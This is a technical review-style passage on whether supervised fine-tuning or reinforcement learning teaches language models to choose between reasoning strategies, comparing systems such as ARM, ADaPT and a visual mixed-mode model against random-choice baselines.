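The 70% is the score estimated above for a model that always chooses the best strategy but carries out each one only as well as it did after SFT. A score well below that would not by itself show that the model chooses poorly, so the experimenters would also need to classify the strategies used in its answers.

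The first result seems most likely, because the two types of problem are easy to tell apart and, in TATA, SFT taught models a similar division between simple word problems and harder maths. If the matched model did choose well, RL's advantage in the original experiment would come from discovering which strategy suits which problem, which the SFT examples didn't show. RL would still be useful for this when nobody knows the right labels.

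The mixed model's own successes could also provide this information for SFT. Suppose a trainer samples solutions to long problems from that model and keeps only the correct ones. If the model chooses its strategy at random and succeeds as often as the single-strategy models did after SFT, about 89% of the correct solutions to evaluation problems will use forward reasoning, and about 78% of those to inversion problems will use backward reasoning. Training on these solutions should teach the model to prefer the suitable strategy for each type of problem. A control using this method would show whether teaching the choice requires RL's more complicated updates or only information about which attempts succeed.

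### When RL settles on one strategy

Two earlier studies found that RL led a model to use one strategy for almost everything. That was the right outcome in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025), where the main task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples give only the answer, while others keep a running tally through the string. With 50-bit strings, the network easily learned to use the tally but could only guess when it answered directly.

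When a quarter of the examples were long, the trained network wrote long answers a quarter of the time. It was right on all of those and on half of the short ones, so its overall accuracy was 62.5%. But with greedy decoding, it always gave short answers and did no better than guessing.

Tsilivis and colleagues show that greedy decoding switches to long answers once the share of examples with long answers, p, reaches a third. A long answer starts by copying the first bit of the string, because that is the tally so far. A short answer is a single bit, which matches the first bit of the string half the time. After writing that bit, the network could be partway through a long answer, with weight p, or at the end of a short one, with weight (1 − p)/2. Stopping is more likely when (1 − p)/2 is greater than p, which is true when p is below 1/3.

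Rewards quickly change the proportions of long and short answers. If all the long answers but only half the short ones are correct, and training keeps only correct answers, the odds of a long answer double in each round. The share of long answers rises from 25% to 40% after one round, but takes four rounds to pass a third if it starts at 5%. Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with reasoning in only 5% of the solutions. SFT levelled off below a model trained with reasoning in every solution, but GRPO soon caught up with that model while making the answers longer.

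In the bit task, the long method is better on every string, so a selector cannot do better than always using it. In the arithmetic task from *Select and Improve*, each strategy is better on about half the problems. The same preference for successful attempts can therefore lead a model to use one strategy in the bit task and two in the arithmetic task.

That explanation doesn't cover everything Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber*. They trained small models from scratch on maths data that included solutions in several recognisable formats, such as the simple Python code of the TinyGSM dataset, the code of OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary language. They then used RL on GSM8K questions, and the models usually settled on a single format, often within one pass through the questions.

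Before RL, a model with 150 million parameters in one run used OpenMathInstruct1 code in 62% of its answers and TinyGSM code in 28%. RL moved it almost entirely to TinyGSM code, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues repeated the run with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training data. The new model started with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM code was still more accurate, but RL moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1 code and its accuracy fell. They call this a failure of RL, though in most of their runs the model settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start.

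The preferred format also depended on model size. After training on all three datasets, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM code, while the one-billion-parameter model moved towards ordinary language. Ordinary language was at first the larger model's rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM code, yet the larger model's final accuracy was higher than the smaller model's. The format that works best before RL may therefore not have the most room to improve.

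All the questions in these RL runs came from GSM8K, so there may have been little reason to use different formats for different questions. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy by format, but not whether different questions suited different formats, so their results don't show how much a good selector could have improved accuracy. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model still gave some answers in ordinary language, and its accuracy was about the same.

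The training settings may matter in *Select and Improve* too. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, three of four runs with the mixed model ended with an average reward of 51–54%, about what a model would earn by using one strategy on every problem. Collapse to a single strategy is a plausible explanation, but they don't report which strategies these runs used, and the high learning rate may have done other damage. The fourth run, which had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, reached 96%.

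Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two related methods concentrate the probability for each problem on a single strategy. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training makes more or less likely together. The mixed model could fit this result and still use two strategies overall, if it used one for some problems and the other for the rest. But in their experiments with two model families, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly under five versions of RL, which they attribute to the loss of strategies that the models still needed.

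### A theory of selection and execution

Cheng and colleagues use a mathematical model that separates selecting a strategy from executing it. The list of strategies is fixed, and only some are valid for each problem. Training adjusts both selection and execution, but the features used to represent problems stay fixed.

The theory assumes that the features of different training problems don't overlap, although the proofs also work under a somewhat weaker condition. A new problem can overlap with several training problems, and this determines what the model does with it. After RL, each strategy's score on a new problem x′ is

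Σᵢ c(x′, xᵢ) · [1 if the strategy is valid for xᵢ, otherwise 0]

where c(x′, xᵢ) is the overlap between the new problem and training problem xᵢ. As the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks towards zero, only the strategies with the highest score survive. If several are tied, the model keeps its original preferences among them. The rule for SFT is similar, but a strategy counts for a training problem only if the example demonstrated it.

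Suppose a new problem overlaps 0.6 with training problem A and 0.4 with training problem B. Both search and code are valid for A, but only code is valid for B. After RL, code scores 1.0 and search scores 0.6, so the model uses code. After SFT on examples that demonstrate search on A and code on B, search scores 0.6 and code scores 0.4, so the model uses search. If only code can solve the new problem, the choice transfers after RL but not after SFT. SFT would also have led to the right choice if the example for A had demonstrated code.

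The theory therefore implies that SFT depends on which valid strategy the examples happen to show, while RL can reinforce valid strategies that the examples leave out. It doesn't rule out teaching selection through SFT. RL can also fail, because if the highest-scoring strategies are all invalid for the new problem, training removes the strategies that would have worked.

The same mechanism can change coverage, the number of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts. A strategy that works on 0.3% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, but that chance falls if RL suppresses the strategy. Raising a success rate from 0.01% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to nearly 100%. Coverage can therefore grow or shrink without the model gaining or losing any strategy.

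Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on maths and compared how many problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts before and after training. On BoxNet, a planning task, the share rose from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, the number fell from 27 of 30 problems to 25, even though single attempts succeeded more often. The AIME result is weak evidence, since the original model had solved one of those two problems only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

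They also had a language model classify the approaches in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, and 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 answers. Those approaches may not have been new, because an approach that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

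The theory is limited as an account of strategy selection because it treats strategies as either valid or invalid, while many real choices are between strategies that both work but have different success rates. Under its assumptions, RL makes every valid strategy succeed almost every time on the training problems. If forward and backward reasoning both count as valid for all the arithmetic problems, the theory predicts that RL would leave the mixed model's random choice unchanged. Its prediction is correct only if the awkward strategy counts as invalid, which is reasonable here because that strategy's success rate stayed near chance.

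Cheng and colleagues also don't measure the overlaps in a real model, so the theory can explain a gain or loss afterwards more easily than it can predict one. Some of the losses they report don't look much like poor strategy selection. In one example, the original Qwen model made a single correct request to a tool. After RL on maths, it made the same request, then invented more of the conversation and repeated the request, which made its answer wrong.

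The theory also can't be used to determine whether RL creates new strategies, because its list of strategies is fixed from the start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in their experiments, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a network to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used RL on strings that often took too many steps to fit within the 256-token limit. The network learned to combine rules, so that it could replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

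Before RL, the network solved none of the problems at the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The new steps combined rules it already knew, so whether they count as new strategies depends partly on the definition. The token limit made shortcuts necessary, which may explain why they appeared here and not in *Select and Improve*.

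Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried SFT on the network's own correct answers. The network improved faster than with RL at first, but then levelled off and used many more invalid shortcuts. An answer can contain an invalid step and still end correctly, and SFT then trains the network to copy the mistake. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it can discourage steps that appear more often in failures than in successes. Training a model on its own correct answers may therefore be enough to teach it which of two known strategies to use, but less effective when it has to work out a new one.

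## Systems that learn strategies from examples and the choice from rewards

An early system for choosing strategies learned only from the model's own correct answers. *SMART* (Liu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) gave seven-billion-parameter models three strategies for school maths: reasoning step by step, splitting a problem into sub-questions, and writing a program. The model picked a strategy for each problem and, if it failed, tried a different one. When a later attempt succeeded, Liu and colleagues recorded that strategy as if the model had chosen it first. They then fine-tuned the model on these records and repeated the process. They call this reinforcement learning, but the update only makes successful choices more likely, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own successes.

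Gemma 7B's score on GSM8K rose from 40.4% with its best fixed strategy, writing programs, to 55.6% after five rounds of training. Much of the gain came from better execution. The trained model scored 49.7% when it reasoned step by step on every problem, up from 40.0% before training. Choosing a strategy added 5.9 points, but the model increasingly chose programs, and Liu and colleagues do not report how it would have scored if it had always written one.

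The second attempts can keep this kind of training from settling on the better strategy. Suppose strategy A solves 60% of some group of problems and B solves 50%, independently, and nothing in a problem shows which will work. If the model starts with A with probability p, A's share of the recorded successes is 0.375 + 0.375p. Over repeated rounds of training, p settles at 0.6, so the model still starts with B 40% of the time, although A is more likely to succeed. Without second attempts, the odds of choosing A would grow by a fifth each round until the model almost always chose it.

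SMART's tests on new data used two other sets of school word problems, where scores ranged from 0.8 points below to 2.9 points above those of the untrained model's best fixed strategy. These tests provide little evidence about new kinds of problem.

### A marker for each strategy

Later systems train in two stages. SFT first teaches the model to begin its response with a marker that names a strategy and to carry out that strategy. RL then trains the choice of marker. The probability of the marker is π(s | x) in Guo and colleagues' formula, and everything after the marker is execution. A researcher can also supply the marker to force the model to use one strategy, and so can measure each strategy separately.

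Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ARM*, used four strategies: a direct answer, short reasoning, code, and a long chain of thought. They needed the first stage because models without it confused the formats, for example by putting short reasoning inside the markers for long reasoning. Their SFT data contained 10,800 questions, each with correct solutions in all four formats, so it gave no information about which format to choose. The fine-tuned 7B model used the formats in about the same proportions on easy, medium and hard tasks. Direct answers were the most common, and on medium tasks only 35.2% of them were right.

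In *ADaPT*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used SFT data that tied the choice of strategy to each question's difficulty. The base model tried each question ten times, and the question counted as easy if more than half the tries succeeded. The data paired 5,000 easy questions with fast solutions and 5,000 hard ones with slow solutions. Even so, the fine-tuned 7B model mixed fast and slow reasoning on both easy and hard benchmarks, and its average score fell from 50.6% before training to 47.3%. They conclude that SFT gives a model no mechanism for selecting a strategy. Another possibility is that the difficulty labels didn't generalise to the test questions. All the training questions came from one set of algebra word problems, while the tests ranged from common sense to competition maths.

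In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with models that can already answer with or without thinking. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of its own correct maths solutions in each mode. The training data did not indicate which mode suited a problem better. The table compares the fine-tuned model with a baseline that chooses at random whether to think, using thinking mode as often as the fine-tuned model does on each benchmark. The baseline's results are calculated from the original model's scores in each mode.

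| Benchmark | Never thinks | Always thinks | Thinks after SFT | Coin | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.1% | 96.6% | 53.5% of the time | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 25.4% | 74.4% | 59.2% of the time | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 64.8% | 59.2% of the time | 46.8% | 46.7% |

The model did no better on these benchmarks than if it had chosen at random, although Kim and colleagues write that SFT already enables routing.

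### Trying to teach the choice with SFT alone

The most direct test of whether SFT can teach the choice uses a model that answers questions about images. In *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025; not the ADaPT team) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to reason in two modes. Text-based reasoning uses ordinary language. Grounded reasoning also gives coordinates for a box around each object it mentions. Text-based reasoning tends to be better at maths, and grounded reasoning at finding objects.

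The first stage used equal amounts of data for the two modes to avoid favouring either. But the two sets came from different sources, and the text-based one included a large maths collection. The mode therefore correlated with the kind of question, and the model seems to have learned this correlation. After SFT, it used grounded reasoning on 1% of questions in MathVerse, a maths benchmark, and 98% of those in V*, a test of finding small objects.

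The model averaged 47.8% over eight benchmarks when it chose its own reasoning mode, and 46.3% when forced to use either mode throughout. It made some mistakes, such as using grounded reasoning for 31% of MathVista, where reasoning in text alone scored two points higher. Li and colleagues cite this example to show that selection is hard to learn through SFT, but the model had still learned enough to gain 1.5 points on average.

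They then tried to improve the choice with a second round of SFT. For each question later used for RL, the fine-tuned model made eight attempts in each mode. Li and colleagues kept the responses from the more accurate mode, or from both modes if they tied, and trained the model on them. The labels were therefore based on the solver's own success rates, as in DOTS. The table compares the result with the first stage and with RL. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of questions on which the model used grounded reasoning.

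| Benchmark | First SFT | Second SFT on better mode | First SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 60.4% / 31% | 59.1% / 86% | 69.8% / 2% |
| MathVision | 23.2% / 5% | 21.2% / 90% | 24.5% / 0% |
| MathVerse | 33.0% / 1% | 30.7% / 59% | 35.2% / 0% |
| WeMath | 29.5% / 78% | 29.1% / 100% | 33.8% / 0% |
| MMStar (mixed) | 54.7% / 90% | 52.8% / 100% | 59.3% / 51% |
| V* (small objects) | 75.5% / 98% | 77.5% / 100% | 77.1% / 99% |
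| POPE (is an object present?) | 89.1% / 94% | 89.5% / 100% | 88.2% / 100% |
| SpatialScore | 16.8% / 96% | 17.6% / 100% | 18.9% / 59% |
| Average accuracy | 47.8% | 47.2% | 50.8% |

Training on the better mode made the model worse at choosing a mode. It used grounded reasoning for almost everything, including maths, and its average score fell by 0.6 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that the labels were collected too early. After the first stage, text-based reasoning could still improve a lot. During RL, grounded reasoning did better on maths for a while, but text-based reasoning then became clearly better. Labels collected once, before this change, would have reinforced a preference that soon became wrong, and SFT could not correct it.

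This is plausible but probably incomplete. When forced to use one mode, the same first-stage model scored higher with text than with grounded reasoning on MathVista (62.5% against 56.4%), MathVision and MathVerse. If the training questions resembled these benchmarks, most of the maths labels should have been "text", even at that early point. Li and colleagues don't report how many labels each mode received. The questions also covered counting objects and locating things in images, so most labels may have been "grounded", and the model may have learned to choose that mode for maths too. With eight tries per mode, many labels would also have been wrong or tied. The weight of a single marker in the SFT loss is an unlikely cause of the bias, because responses in the two modes were about equally long during RL.

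The experiment comes close to a control missing from *Select and Improve*, in which each problem would be matched with its better strategy. It shows that labels based on a model's own success rates can make its choices worse. This doesn't rule out teaching the choice by SFT, since Yue and colleagues' planner learned from similar labels. Their solver never changed, so the labels could not go out of date, and each label came with a written reason.

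RL's lead over the second round of SFT also isn't all due to better choices. RL raised the score of the better fixed mode from 46.3% to 49.3%, and letting the model choose its mode added 1.5 points to that score both before and after RL. The model's choices did improve by another measure. Before RL, using the better mode for each benchmark would have scored 48.3%, half a point more than the model's own choices. After RL, it would have scored 50.0%, 0.8 points less than the model's own choices.

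Li and colleagues take a similar comparison as evidence that the model chooses well from question to question. But on MathVision and WeMath, the RL-trained model used text for almost every question, yet scored 1.5 and 1.2 points higher than when it was forced to use text. Its choice of mode can explain very little of that difference. The model could also switch modes and try again if it ran out of tokens before answering, which may account for some of the difference.

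### Why rewards favour one mode

All these systems risk collapsing into a single strategy when trained with ordinary GRPO. ARM's 7B model came to rely on long chains of thought within about ten training steps, and ADaPT's comparison model reasoned slowly on nearly every problem, easy or hard. Both were rewarded for correct answers regardless of length, and slow reasoning was the most accurate mode overall.

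By that standard, collapse was close to the right result. Wu and colleagues' finished model averaged 74.5% accuracy when forced to use a long chain of thought on every problem, and 72.0% when it chose for itself. Choosing cut the average response from 1,047 tokens to 766, but a reward that ignores tokens does not favour giving up accuracy for shorter responses.

The vision model's preference for grounded reasoning, left over from SFT, was a more serious problem. Plain GRPO strengthened this preference instead of teaching the model to choose the best mode for each kind of question, because GRPO can't compare two modes on a question if all the model's attempts use the same one.

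Wu and colleagues prevented collapse by giving extra reward to rare formats. Their reward for a correct answer, in simplified form, is

1 + ½ · (G/F − 1) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here G is the number of attempts at a question, F is the number that used the same format, t is the current training step and T is the last one. Suppose one of eight attempts is a direct answer and the other seven use long reasoning. At the start of training, a correct direct answer gets a reward of 8 and a correct long one gets 1.14. Halfway through, the rewards are 4.5 and 1.07, and by the end both are 1.

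The formula has no term for length, yet the model learned to write less. When all eight attempts at a question are right, plain GRPO doesn't adjust the model, but early in this training the bonus makes the direct answer more likely. After the bonus fades, questions that both formats solve no longer affect the choice of format, but questions that need long reasoning still push the model towards it. This may be how the model learned to adapt to difficulty. Its successor, *ARM2* (2025), has five formats and adds an explicit length penalty.

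### Rewarding the choice separately from the answer

Li and colleagues used a different method to prevent collapse in their vision model. For each question, they forced four attempts in each mode, so neither could disappear from training. They also gave the marker its own advantage, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers a token's probability. For the grounded marker it is

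A_grounded = Φ((μ_grounded − μ_text) / √(σ²_grounded + σ²_text))

and for the text marker it is 1 − A_grounded. Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards in each mode, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result estimates the probability that a grounded attempt will earn more than a text-based one. All other tokens get the usual GRPO advantage.

Suppose text reasoning succeeds on three of four attempts and grounded reasoning on one of four. The means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both variances are 0.1875, so the advantages are about 0.79 for the text marker and 0.21 for the grounded marker. Because both modes get the same number of attempts, these advantages push the probability of choosing text towards 79%, if we ignore the limits on how far each update can move the model. SFT with soft labels of 79% and 21% would push it towards the same value.

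This version of RL therefore trains the choice of mode much as SFT would on soft labels that the current model keeps updating. That fits Li and colleagues' explanation of why their second round of SFT, which used labels collected once, failed. It also suggests that up-to-date information about each mode's success matters more than whether the training counts as SFT or RL.

Plain GRPO averaged 49.6% on the eight benchmarks. Forcing equal attempts raised this to 50.3%, and adding the separate advantage raised it to 50.8%. Some effect of the SFT data remained after RL. When Li and colleagues used three grounded examples for every text-based one in SFT, the model used grounded reasoning on 80% of SpatialScore after RL, compared with 40% when they reversed the ratio.

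In ADaPT, the reason for separating the two rewards is cost. A length penalty on a whole response lowers the reward for every token in a long, correct solution, including steps the model needed. Once the model has chosen slow reasoning, only the correctness of the answer should matter. ADaPT therefore gives the slow marker an additional reward of its own:

r_slow = −[α(Acc_fast − γ) + (1 − α)(Acc_fast − Acc_slow)]

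Acc_fast and Acc_slow are the success rates of the two modes, γ is the accuracy at which fast reasoning counts as reliable, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the slow marker's extra reward is −0.15 on an easy problem where fast reasoning succeeds 95% of the time and slow reasoning always succeeds. This penalty outweighs the 0.05 gain from higher accuracy, so the model learns to answer quickly. On a hard problem with success rates of 20% for fast reasoning and 60% for slow, the extra reward is +0.4, and both terms favour slow reasoning.

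As in the vision model, ADaPT forces half of the attempts to start in each mode. GRPO normally limits how far an update can change a token's probability, and with forced starts this limit often blocked learning at the marker. ADaPT therefore uses a different limit for the marker alone.

Kim and colleagues went further and applied RL only to the first token, which decides whether the model thinks. They call this root-token policy optimization. The model still writes full answers during training so that a program can check them, but the loss excludes them. For a 7B model writing long answers, they estimate that this lowers peak memory from 436 to 155 gibibytes. It is also a cleaner test of selection, because execution barely changed. With thinking forced, Qwen3-8B's score over the three maths benchmarks went from 78.1% to 77.3%.

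For problem x and mode m, the advantage is

A_m(x) = (C_m(x) − μ_m) / σ_m

C_m(x) is the number of correct answers in eight attempts, and μ_m and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation of that number for the same mode across the training batch. Suppose that on one problem, answering without thinking succeeds four times, against an average of two, and thinking succeeds six times, against an average of seven. Although thinking is more reliable on this problem, training favours not thinking because the formula compares each mode with its own average. This prevents a general drift towards the more accurate mode, but it can lower accuracy.

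Kim and colleagues also multiply the rewards for not thinking by 1 + 1/16 to encourage shorter answers. This has practically no effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant multiplier.

After this training, Qwen3-8B thought on only 25% of MATH500 problems and still solved 90.5%. Choosing at random when to think, at the same rate, would have solved about 87%, so the model had learned to pick out some of the problems that need thinking. On the two AIME sets, it solved 52.9% and 42.5%, no better than random choice at 53.0% and 44.2%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B thought on 32% of MATH500 and about 95% of AIME, so it had learned to tell the two benchmarks apart, but its scores within each were at best about what random choice would give.

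A more recent system goes back to something closer to a label. In Kulkarni and Fazli (2026), in *Video-FLAIR*, a model that answers questions about images and video makes eight attempts at each question, two in each of three modes and two in which it chooses. The training program uses the six forced attempts to score each mode:

utility = (accuracy + δ · grounding) · (1 − cost)

Grounding is a second model's rating of how well the reasoning matches the image or video, and δ is its weight. A free attempt gets a bonus if it used the mode with the highest utility and a penalty if it didn't. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on MathVista was 68.4% before training, 68.6% after SFT and 73.8% after RL. The forced attempts also train the model to carry out each mode, so these scores don't measure how much its choice of mode improved.

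### What the choice is worth

Choosing a mode is meant to save tokens, so a fair baseline chooses randomly between two fixed modes and uses the same average number of tokens. The first two rows of the table use each trained model's scores in its forced modes, and the third uses the original Qwen3-8B. Average token counts are in brackets.

| System | Cheaper mode | Slow mode | Learned choice | Coin with the same tokens |
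|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM, 7B | 67.5% (497) | 74.5% (1,047) | 72.0% (766) | 70.9% |
| ADaPT, 7B | 57.9% (423) | 63.7% (1,569) | 62.7% (1,031) | 61.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-8B on maths | 43.4% (3,308) | 78.6% (11,970) | 62.0% (9,202) | 67.4% |

ARM and ADaPT score one to two points higher than a baseline that picks between their modes at random and uses the same number of tokens, so they do match modes to problems. For ARM, the shorter mode in this baseline is code, which gives the highest random score for that number of tokens. The system of Kim and colleagues scores more than five points below its baseline. One reason is that SFT tended to lengthen the answers Qwen3 gives without thinking. Another is that a model that reserves thinking for hard problems uses more tokens each time it thinks.

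None of the three beats its own slow mode on accuracy, because slow reasoning was the better mode on nearly every benchmark. The main exception was CommonsenseQA, where ARM scored 86.1% when it chose the mode itself and 84.0% when it always used long reasoning. The vision model did beat its best fixed mode, because each of its modes is clearly better at some tasks.

### Kinds of problem missing from the RL training

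ARM and ADaPT both used common-sense questions, school maths and competition maths for RL. ARM's most unfamiliar test was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that includes manipulating symbols according to rules. It scored 61.4% there, two points more than choosing strategies at random with the same number of tokens, but always using long reasoning scored 66.9%. ADaPT scored 48.5% on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, where choosing at random would have scored 47.0% and slow reasoning 49.8%. These results are slight evidence that the choice transfers, at least as an estimate of how difficult a question is.

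Kim and colleagues trained only on maths but also tested on programming and graduate-level science. After RL, Qwen3-8B used thinking mode on 61% of these problems and scored 45.4% on average. Based on its scores when forced to use each mode, choosing between the modes at random would have averaged about 46.5%, so there is no sign that the learned choice transferred. Kim and colleagues warn that such a selector can be brittle in real use and that its threshold for thinking may need adjusting for each dataset.

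The vision model's RL data covered maths, counting, science, documents and locating objects, so most of its test questions were of familiar kinds. In a harder test, an ablation, Li and colleagues limited RL to object counting and simple geometry. Average accuracy still rose from 47.8% to 49.0%, but accuracy on POPE fell from 89.1% to 82.1%. The fully trained model has a similar POPE score when forced to use text, so the ablated model may have started choosing the wrong mode there. Li and colleagues don't report which modes it chose.

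They also examined what the model attends to just before it writes the marker. On MMStar, 97% of its attention went to the text and 3% to the image. In examples from several benchmarks, it focused on words such as "perimeter", "area" and "person". These words could serve as surface cues, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what causes a choice. Slightly blurring the images barely changed the choices, which is consistent with the model relying mostly on the question.

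Removing the descriptions of the two modes from the prompt also made little difference, with average accuracy falling from 50.8% to 50.5%. The model had evidently learned the modes in training and didn't need the descriptions. It might therefore ignore the description of a new mode, just as the Sokoban models ignored new command names.

### Models in commercial use

Some commercial models also decide how much to think. Kim and colleagues describe the routing in GPT-5 and Claude as a black box, citing documents that OpenAI published in 2025 and Anthropic in 2024. Users can measure how response length varies with the question, but this doesn't reveal whether the model learned the choice from labels or rewards, or whether a separate selector makes it. Results from small open models therefore can't show how commercial models learned to choose, or how well their choices transfer.

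## Whether a model can foresee which strategy will work for it

A selector can choose well on new kinds of problem only if it has information that predicts how well each strategy will work. Using that information takes several abilities. Given a long multiplication, a model might predict whether it will get the answer right, predict that code would work better than written steps, and then write code because of that prediction. A model can have only some of these abilities. For example, it might predict that it is likely to fail but not which strategy would help, or it might have the information to choose well and not use it.

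### Asking an untrained model to choose

The simplest way to select a strategy is to let the model pick one without extra training. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues compared this with prescribing a strategy, using two sets of logic puzzles. In TruthQuest, the solver works out who is lying, and in ZebraLogic, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. One prompt left the strategy open, and four others each described one, such as making a supposition and looking for contradictions, or building a chain of implications.

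The prompts did change how the models reasoned. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, built a chain of implications in 12% of a sample of answers when the strategy was open, and in 61% when the prompt asked for it. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Prompt | TruthQuest, Phi-4 | TruthQuest, R1-Distill-7B | ZebraLogic, Phi-4 | ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy left open | 47.2% | 63.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
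| Worst prescribed strategy | 45.1% | 61.4% | 25.1% | 31.0% |
| Best prescribed strategy | 49.0% | 63.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| At least one of the four succeeds | 82.9% | 90.1% | 37.7% | 36.4% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the last row as an oracle and conclude that models would do much better if they could choose a strategy. But luck alone could explain the higher score in that row. If Phi-4 had a 47% chance of solving any TruthQuest puzzle with any strategy, at least one of four independent tries would succeed on 92% of puzzles, more than the 82.9% in the table. To show that choosing a strategy could help, they would have needed to compare the four strategies with four tries of a single prompt.

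Their results by puzzle size are better evidence. On small ZebraLogic puzzles, Phi-4 scored 65.3% when told to use a chain of implications and 58.6% when the strategy was left open. On large ones, it scored 9.4% with the chain and 15.1% with the strategy left open. A rule that prescribed the chain only for small puzzles would score 29.2% overall, about two points more than the best fixed prompt. This rule was derived from the results themselves, and it wouldn't suit Qwen3-8B, which shows no such reversal, but Phi-4 did not find it when left to choose.

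Other systems choose by trying strategies out. Zhang and colleagues also had R1-Distill check the four finished answers to each puzzle and picked the one it rated most likely to be sound. This raised R1-Distill's TruthQuest score to 74.1% when the answers were its own. In *MetaScale*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues use a reward model to rate the results of different strategies and decide which to try next. Both methods depend on recognising a good answer, so neither requires predicting which strategy will work.

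*Meta Thinker* (2025) does require foresight, since its prompt has the model select one of several reasoning styles or compose a new one. Its abstract reports gains in accuracy and token use but gives no figures or baselines, so readers cannot tell whether the model beat the best fixed strategy. The step-by-step system of Jiang and colleagues beat its strongest baseline by about five points with each of two models, but it also runs code, generates images with another model and explores up to five approaches in separate calls. Comparing it with a version that picks its modes at random would show how much of the gain came from choosing well.

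Untrained models can adapt to an obvious feature of a problem. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) used puzzles in which the solver must find a pair of variables that fits a series of trials. Models mostly checked every pair when there were fewer than about four variables, but moved towards eliminating pairs one trial at a time when there were more. This change is sensible, but a model could make it from the number of variables alone, without estimating its own chances of success.

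Asking a model for such an estimate directly works less well. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models rated their own skill at a task from its description, and these ratings did not reliably predict success.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside models for the difference between having a reasoning behaviour and using it at the right time. They compared base models with "thinking" models made from them by further training:

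1. They recorded the thinking model's internal activity for each sentence of its reasoning. A small network sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories of behaviour, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its internal activity.
3. They had the base model solve problems with the thinking model running alongside. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activity determined which vector to add to the base model.

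For four thinking models trained by RL alone, this hybrid closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models on three sets of maths problems by steering only about 5–12% of tokens. On MATH500, for example, the hybrid raised Qwen2.5-32B from 61.1% to 81.8%, while the RL-trained model scored 95.8%.

The hybrid closed only 8.5% of the gap for the four models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The paper gives 11%, apparently because its average includes a fifth model trained with both SFT and RL. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning teaches new ones.

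The timing matters. Picking the behaviour at random in two of the RL pairs cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. But all the timing in the hybrid comes from the thinking model, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model can tell which behaviour would help. It also concerns small decisions, such as whether to check a step now, rather than which strategy suits a whole problem.

The low figure for SFT is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be bad at capturing what SFT changed. The SFT models also learned from complete reasoning traces, so the result has little bearing on training with strategy labels. Some of the gap that the hybrid closed for the RL models may not involve reasoning. The 32B base model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7B one (69.5% against 71.5%), which suggests that something simpler, such as answer format,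 lowered its score.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a smaller intervention. It changes one internal state per question, and a model prompted for a direct answer then reasons in far fewer tokens. However, it calculates the change from a chain of thought for the same question, so the model has to use the longer strategy first.

### Predicting success before answering

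There is good evidence that a model's internal activity predicts whether it will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activity without changing the model. The probes used the activity after the model had read a problem but before it wrote anything.

The table shows their results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three levels of reasoning effort, on maths problems. AUROC is the probability that a problem the model solves gets a higher prediction than one it fails, so random guessing scores 0.5.

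| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, probe | AUROC, words in the problem | AUROC, length of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

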